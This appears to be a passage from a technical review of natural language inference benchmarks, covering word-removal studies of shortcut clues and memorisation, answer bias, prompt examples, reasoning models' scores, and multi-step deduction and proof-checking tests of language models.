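Prompted language models have had less opportunity than fine-tuned encoders to learn a dataset's clues, but the web text they trained on may have included the test pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for both clue use and memorisation by damaging the pairs. With the nouns removed, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "There are animals outdoors" becomes "There are outdoors". In earlier experiments of this kind, human readers found many of the damaged pairs difficult or impossible to label.

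They tested eight language models and several fine-tuned encoders on MultiNLI, ANLI and other tasks, removing one class of words at a time or shuffling the word order. To compare systems that start from different accuracies, they compute the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{perturbed} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean} - \text{chance}}$$

A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so its accuracy fell from 54.5 points above chance to 39.5. $R$ is the percentage of that above-chance accuracy the model kept, here $100 \times 39.5 / 54.5 \approx 72$. An $R$ of 100 would mean accuracy didn't drop, and an $R$ of 0 would mean it fell to chance.

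Damaged text also makes language models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of intact pairs. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each label's average score before picking the highest-scoring label. This raised DeepSeek's $R$ on MultiNLI from 22 to 49.

| System | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
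|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | – | – |

With nouns removed, every system that answers directly kept more on MultiNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

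Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model less dependent on clues, because it comes from one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored on raw accuracy. Scoring on raw accuracy can by itself hide the gap between the two tasks. It would have put DeepSeek's MultiNLI figure at 22. The paper says that every other system kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but its figures show that Mistral Large 3, also scored on raw accuracy, kept only 1.6 times as much.

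### Had the models seen the answers?

MultiNLI has been online for years, so memorisation could explain why models do well on damaged pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for it in three ways.

In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to supply a word that had been hidden from an item. It succeeded on 43% to 70% of the items in the sentence-pair tasks, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, success fell to between 23% and 35%, with no marked difference between MultiNLI and ANLI.

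They also measured how much probability two models gave to the least likely words in each item, since a model should give even those words a fairly high probability if it has memorised the text. By this measure, the items most familiar to OLMo 3 32B came from the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages. Qwen showed no such pattern.

Finally, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word matches. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MultiNLI's. They found 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. The models had therefore seen more of ANLI's source text, yet they lost more on ANLI. The loss was also no smaller on pairs whose premise was in the training data than on the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about four would be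 expected to by chance. These checks make memorisation unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't exclude it, because a search for exact matches misses paraphrased copies and the other companies' training data are not public.

Clues in the hypothesis explained more, at least for some models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, then compared how language models did on the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the pairs the classifier got right. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never", OLMo lost more on those pairs. Qwen and the smaller OLMo behaved the same way, but the hosted models mostly did not. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the pairs the classifier got right.

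### New pairs that no model had seen

For a cleaner test, they built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. For 168 pairs, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and imitated its examples. For 148, their instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs each match a sentence from the first version of a new article with one from the current version, and the main comparison leaves them out. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and a pair stayed in only if the volunteers agreed with that label.

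The advantage on MultiNLI should disappear on new text if it comes from memorisation, and should appear only on pairs written in MultiNLI's style if it comes from clues.

| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: without clues | Only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
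| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With the nouns removed, all eight models, even Grok, kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed for all seven models that took that test. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all labelled the same few hundred pairs, and a quirk of those pairs would affect every model.

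The new pairs also exaggerate MultiNLI's clues. The hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs right, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, as Proebsting and Poliak's results would suggest. It scored 41.9% on the pairs without known clues, which is still above chance. The hypotheses without clues are also longer, and most pairs had only one volunteer's label. None of this easily explains why the order reverses when the function words are removed, and that reversal is the best evidence that the clues matter.

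A model can also answer correctly without the evidence if it has already learned the relevant facts. On 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passage. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the most common answer, so the wording did not reveal the answers, and the models most likely used biology they had already learned.

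### Whether a model uses the clues it could use

A model may still be reasoning when it labels a pair correctly with the nouns removed. "A man is sleeping" and "A man is awake" become "A is sleeping" and "A is awake", which still conflict, and a model has to compare the two sentences to detect the conflict. On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its performance without nouns but only 39% without the premise, and GPT-4o kept 56% and 26%. Much of the performance that remained without nouns therefore depended on the rest of the premise, whether through real inference or through another shortcut such as word overlap.

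The contrast with ANLI also depends on which words are removed. When only the premise was removed, GPT-4o kept 37% on ANLI, more than on MultiNLI, and DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer showed the same reversal. ANLI's hypotheses may contain facts that these models remember from Wikipedia, and removing the nouns removes those facts.

More importantly, only a damaged pair forces the model to work with partial text. When the text was intact, the eight models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the new pairs that had no known clues, so they don't need those clues. On an ordinary MultiNLI pair, the clue and the inference usually lead to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore treat their results as evidence about the benchmark more than about the models.

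To tell guessing from reasoning, a tester needs examples where the two lead to different labels. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI pairs whose label a simple model could guess from surface clues, then rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one hypothesis, a little girl rides her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the label was contradiction, but the new premise puts her in the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label.

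RoBERTa gave the new label for about 73% of 300 such pairs, although its training data were full of artefacts. Its accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. Added detail may be the clue it was least able to override. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and to prompted models, and found that some models still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses the same idea for training, with a language model writing the altered pairs.

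## What the scores of language models show

Developers rarely publish NLI scores for new language models. *Lost in Inference* reports that, as of late 2024, the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include any, and those covered only part of ANLI. Most available scores therefore come from separate studies, which don't always use the same pairs, prompts or method of extracting answers.

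### Six base models in 2024

*Lost in Inference*, by Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, tested whether NLI could still distinguish between language models. It covered the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The five benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains them.

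With no solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. Adding one example improved their scores a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models scored 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none scored above 70% on ANLI.

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama had got wrong. All left some room for interpretation. In one, the speaker of the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI. In another, the model gave the answer that 66 of 100 people had chosen, but the original gold label was different. The model also labelled some equally doubtful pairs correctly, so doubt about the label doesn't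 by itself explain the errors.

The scores on ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, all of which had divided the original annotators, give a better idea of how high a model could be expected to score. The largest Llama matched 64.0% of the original gold labels and 69.7% of the majority labels from the 100 newer votes on each pair. A model that always predicted the newer majority would match only 68% of the original labels, because relabelling changed the other 32%. Judging by Jiang and de Marneffe's sample, a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the majority only about 65% of the time, slightly less often than the largest Llama did.

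In 2020, Nie and colleagues found that better models' label probabilities were no closer to the annotators' vote shares than those of weaker models. Madaan and colleagues later found that larger models' probabilities were closer, and that the gap narrowed steadily during training. Every model was still much further from the annotators' vote shares than a second group of annotators would be.

### Scores on intact pairs in late 2026

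Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's word-removal experiments also produced recent scores on intact test pairs. The table gives plain accuracy, with no examples in the prompt. RTE here is a two-label test set of 277 pairs, and the ANLI column averages all three rounds.

| System | MultiNLI | ANLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 91.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 87.0% |
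| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 56.1% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 80.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 88.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 80.9% |

The study leaves out the leading models from Anthropic and Google, and its only OpenAI model dates from 2024, so current systems may score higher.

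The MultiNLI column ranks the models in a strange order for a test of reasoning. OLMo 3 7B, a small base model, beats GPT-4o by seven points and Grok 4.7 by 17, but on ANLI it comes last, 20 points behind GPT-4o. Fine-tuned models from years ago score higher on MultiNLI than any model in the table. A comparison in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists Google's T5 at 92.2% and the encoder DeBERTa at 91.1%. Those models had trained on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs, which also taught them how the dataset's annotators used the labels.

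### Splits, answer bias and examples in the prompt

The 70% that no model exceeded on ANLI in 2024 comes from the development set of round 3 alone, the hardest round, so it is not directly comparable with Qwen's 75.2% in 2026. The choice of round alone can change a score by about 17 points. After a correction for answer bias, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3.

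Answer bias, a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the text, can cost almost as much. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 63% of intact MultiNLI pairs, although no label covers more than about 36% of them. At least 27% of its answers therefore had to be wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - (0.63 - 0.36) = 0.73$$

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' corrected figures imply that this model would be about 82% accurate without its constant preference for one answer, compared with 67.2% in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of the pairs, so its score probably understates its ability too. Grok 4.7 doesn't return scores for its answers, so nobody can apply the same correction to it.

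Dikaios and colleagues measured how much the examples in a prompt affect performance. They gave five small instruction-tuned models between zero and 15 solved examples and repeated each condition with ten different sets. The table shows the results on MultiNLI as F1 scores averaged over the three labels, so a model that rarely predicts one of the labels scores lower.

| Model | No examples | Best prompt | What the best prompt contained |
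|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.45 | one entailment example |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | one entailment example |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.72 | ten examples |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 15 examples |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.51 | 0.81 | 15 examples |

Phi-4-mini's score rose by 30 points when only the number of examples in its prompt changed. With no examples, it trailed Mistral by 18 points. A few examples did not help, and with one it gave the MultiNLI pairs all the same label. With 15, it equalled Gemma, which has more than twice as many parameters.

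The example's label also matters. With one neutral example, the total variation distance between Llama 3.2's answers and the gold labels was 0.607. This distance is the total amount by which overused labels exceed their share of the gold labels. Since the three gold labels are equally common, a distance of 0.607 means the model gave a single label to about 94% of the pairs. With one entailment example, the distance fell to 0.278.

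Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few examples are often enough and that adding more usually doesn't help. Their own results for MultiNLI don't really support this, since three of the five models did best with 10 or 15. The best scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same pairs they report results on.

### Why would a reasoning model do worse on MultiNLI?

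Grok 4.7 has the highest ANLI score in the table and the second-lowest MultiNLI score. One possible explanation is bad luck, since it saw only 400 pairs per task. The standard error for 71.8% on 400 pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.718 \times 0.282}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way. That is enough to make its ANLI lead over Qwen uncertain, but it cannot account for a gap of 17 points on MultiNLI.

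Grok may also have made real errors, or it may apply a stricter standard than the annotators did. The new pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built provide some evidence for a stricter standard. Their volunteers chose entailment only when it held that "if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true", a more explicit rule than MultiNLI's "definitely correct". Grok, OLMo 3 7B and GPT-4o each got 98.2% of the 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style right, yet their scores on MultiNLI itself differ by up to 17 points. That difference isn't due to their ability to draw plain inferences from short sentences. The new pairs are easy, though, so Grok could still make real errors on MultiNLI's harder ones.

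Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested more directly whether reasoning models tend to apply formal rules. They had Gemini 3 Flash generate short arguments from a few examples of each of ten patterns, and kept 200 of them. Ordinary judgement differs from formal logic on some of the patterns.

| Argument | Everyday judgement | Standard logic |
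|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside | reject | accept |
| You are obliged to tell the truth, so you are obliged to tell the truth or lie | reject | accept |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | accept | reject |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | accept | reject |

Where logic and everyday judgement agreed, the four reasoning models were almost always right. Where they differed, the models' agreement with everyday judgement dropped sharply, and it was close to zero on arguments like the one about the blue car. Ordinary models asked to write out their reasoning often did better, including some built from the same base model as a reasoning model. Telling the models to judge by common sense and relevance moved them all towards the everyday answers, but not the whole way. People with training in logic, not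 a sample of ordinary readers, selected the arguments, so the everyday answers partly reflect experts' ideas of what ordinary people accept.

Most MultiNLI pairs look nothing like these arguments, so a study of real NLI pairs is more relevant to Grok's score. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared seven open reasoning models' answers to ChaosNLI's pairs before and after reasoning. Accuracy on the SNLI pairs rose for all seven. On the MultiNLI pairs it fell for five, in one case from 70.5% to 61.4%, but four of those five moved closer to how the 100 annotators had split their votes. A drop in accuracy on disputed pairs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands them less well. However, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns that long reasoning can make models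 trained on automatically checkable answers worse at predicting how annotators will divide.

Grok does best on ANLI, which counts against the explanation that it applies a stricter standard and rejects whatever the premise merely suggests. That standard should lower its score more on ANLI than on MultiNLI, because Havaldar and colleagues' classifier found a much larger share of implied entailments in ANLI. Perhaps ANLI's longer passages state more of what the reader needs, but nobody has checked this.

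The explanations make different predictions, so a fairly cheap experiment could separate them.

| Explanation | Score on the rest of MultiNLI | Which pairs it gets wrong | People relabel its errors under a "must be true" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | rises | no pattern | they side with the gold label |
| Stricter standard | stays low | entailments and contradictions that it calls neutral | they side with the model |
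| Real errors | stays low | some on which all annotators agreed | they side with the gold label |

Grok mislabelled about 113 of the 400 pairs. People would have to relabel those and a similar number that it got right, without knowing which were which. Relabelling would work better than telling the model which standard to use, because Ozeki and colleagues found that such instructions have only a limited effect. A model that favoured the label "neutral" could look strict, but it would also choose "neutral" for pairs where even the strict rule gives a clear entailment.

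### What a correct label proves

With three labels to choose from, the odds of guessing ten NLI pairs in a row correctly are 1 in 59,049. A high score therefore rules out chance, but it doesn't show which steps led to the labels or whether those steps were valid. It is also weak evidence that a model can follow long arguments, because most pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI need only a step or two, such as getting from "dogs" to "animals".

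A wrong label can be just as uninformative about reasoning. When one model labeled two identical statements "neutral", De Paiva and colleagues classed this as a reasoning error, but the model may have applied the wrong definition of "neutral".

Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help. Chen and colleagues gave each of their seven models the reasoning that the others had written. On the MultiNLI pairs, differences between the reasoning texts explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, so it hardly mattered which model answered. When the researchers cut off the last tenth of each text, that share fell to 65%, and on the SNLI pairs it fell from 99% to 44%. They suspect this is because the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer. The earlier steps may well have produced that answer, but an experimenter can't tell from the label alone.

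Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models do NLI by powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning, because their scores fall on unfamiliar kinds of data. The evidence is mostly old. It comes from BERT, which did badly outside its training domain, and from a 2024 test on sentences from computer science papers. In that test, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 score of 77, compared with 89 for human experts, 80 for non-experts and 52 for Llama 2. But RoBERTa lost only about two points on an unfamiliar branch of computer science. The models of 2026 also labelled nearly all of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new, clue-free pairs correctly. Pattern recognition may still be the right description of how models do NLI, but it now has to account for their success on unfamiliar pairs as well as their failures.

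### Following rules for 22 steps

One way to test multi-step reasoning is to use problems that can't be solved in a single step. In RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021), a model gets a list of facts and rules and has to decide whether a statement follows. For example, if Anne is kind, all kind people are patient and all patient people are calm, it takes two steps to conclude that Anne is calm. ProofWriter's longest proofs have five steps. GPT-5 solves nearly all problems of this length. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that it scored at least 99.5% at every depth from 0 to 9 on a test that grades problems by depth.

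*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses problems up to depth 22, written as programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under a typical rule, $p(x, y)$ is true if $q(y, x)$ and $s(x)$ are. To prove $p(a, b)$, a model has to establish $q(b, a)$, with the names reversed, and $s(a)$, then find the rules or facts behind each of those. Every program comes with one question whose answer is "provable" and another whose proof the researchers broke by changing a single fact. The longest programs run to about 62,000 tokens, but an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even those in half a second.

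All eight models did well on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most scored near the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at depth 20. Part of the difficulty is the length of the text, and the number of steps matters too. With the length held at about 2,600 tokens, the average accuracy of four open models still fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10.

The most useful result for NLI is that a model can label a statement correctly for the wrong reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of the 100 unprovable statements unprovable, but its explanations mentioned the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, the explanation wrongly said that a fact was missing when the program contains or implies it. In the rest, the explanation was vague or absent. OpenAI shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so some of the vague answers may have had a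 sound basis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled 91 of the 100 unprovable statements correctly, but it also called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable.

"Unprovable" is similar here to "neutral" in NLI. Both are the natural answer when a model fails to find a proof, so a model that often fails can still score well on a test set with many such items.

### Models that reject their own steps

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid goes further and requires a proof as the answer. In one of its tasks, a model writes proofs for 300 problems in a stripped-down logical notation, and a program finds the first step that doesn't follow.

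The mistakes can be elementary. GPT-5.2 derived $A_{15}$ from "$A_{16}$ or $A_{15}$". Gemini 3.1 derived $A_4$ from $A_{10}$ and the rule that $A_4$ implies $A_{10}$, which is like concluding that it has rained because the streets are wet. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each of 928 flawed proofs by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it, as a separate question, whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every step, gave counterexamples, and on average rated the questions as easy or trivial.

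That separate question is an NLI item in symbols, with a premise, a hypothesis and a choice of label. On this evidence, a model can score 100% on such items and still rely on the same invalid inferences in a longer task. Even a hard, well-labelled benchmark of isolated pairs would not have revealed the problem.

GPT-5.2 was the most reliable of the nine models, with a logical error in 58 of its 300 proofs, or 19%. The paper puts the chance at nearly 40%, but it gets this figure by reading a logarithmic index as a probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had errors in 161 proofs, or 54%. GPT-5.2 made about one error in every 109 lines and GPT-5 one in every 25. Some of the errors may be careless slips. For example, Gemini 3.1 may have confused a premise with a neighbouring one that would have made its inference valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that a competent mathematician would not make such errors.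 That seems slightly overstated, though people do usually notice them on rereading.

Proof checking, another ProofGrid task, has the same weakness as NLI because the answer is mostly a label. Of its 300 proofs, 247 are correct, so a program that approved everything would score 82%. GPT-5.2 scored 84% overall and 64% on the 53 faulty proofs, where it had to locate the error.

All of this is compatible with AI systems being able to produce long, valid proofs. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open Erdős problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

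### What formal proofs leave out

One argument for NLI is that it tests ordinary language, unlike the Prolog and ProofGrid tests. Al-Negheimish and colleagues chose Prolog to avoid ambiguity and exclude the models' background knowledge, and ProofGrid uses meaningless letters. A model could score perfectly on both and still fail to infer that "the man" and "a man" may be different people, or that somebody who is too tired for a party would rather stay at home.

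Formal tests also measure how well a model handles notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs for 94% of the problems in ProofGrid's simplest division. For another task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou used shorter problems, most of them from the same source, but required a different proof system, the Hilbert calculus, which even logicians find awkward to use. The logic was no harder, but the proofs were harder to write down, and Gemini scored 12%, even with allowances for minor slips in syntax.

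A model that reasons well in symbols may not reason well in English. The reasoning models in Ozeki and colleagues' study did worst where standard logic and ordinary English differ. For example, someone told "You may have cake or fruit" would normally infer that they may have cake, but standard logic doesn't license that inference.

The premises and conclusions in FOLIO, a dataset from 2022, are written in English and translated into first-order logic, so a program can confirm whether each conclusion is true, false or undetermined. The labels therefore don't depend on a vote, but a model still has to interpret the English sentences. It usually has to combine several premises, as in parts of FraCaS. Whoever writes the translation must first choose one reading of each sentence, so a dataset of this kind excludes most pairs on which careful readers disagree, including the complaint about a stadium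 that squeezes in forty thousand people.
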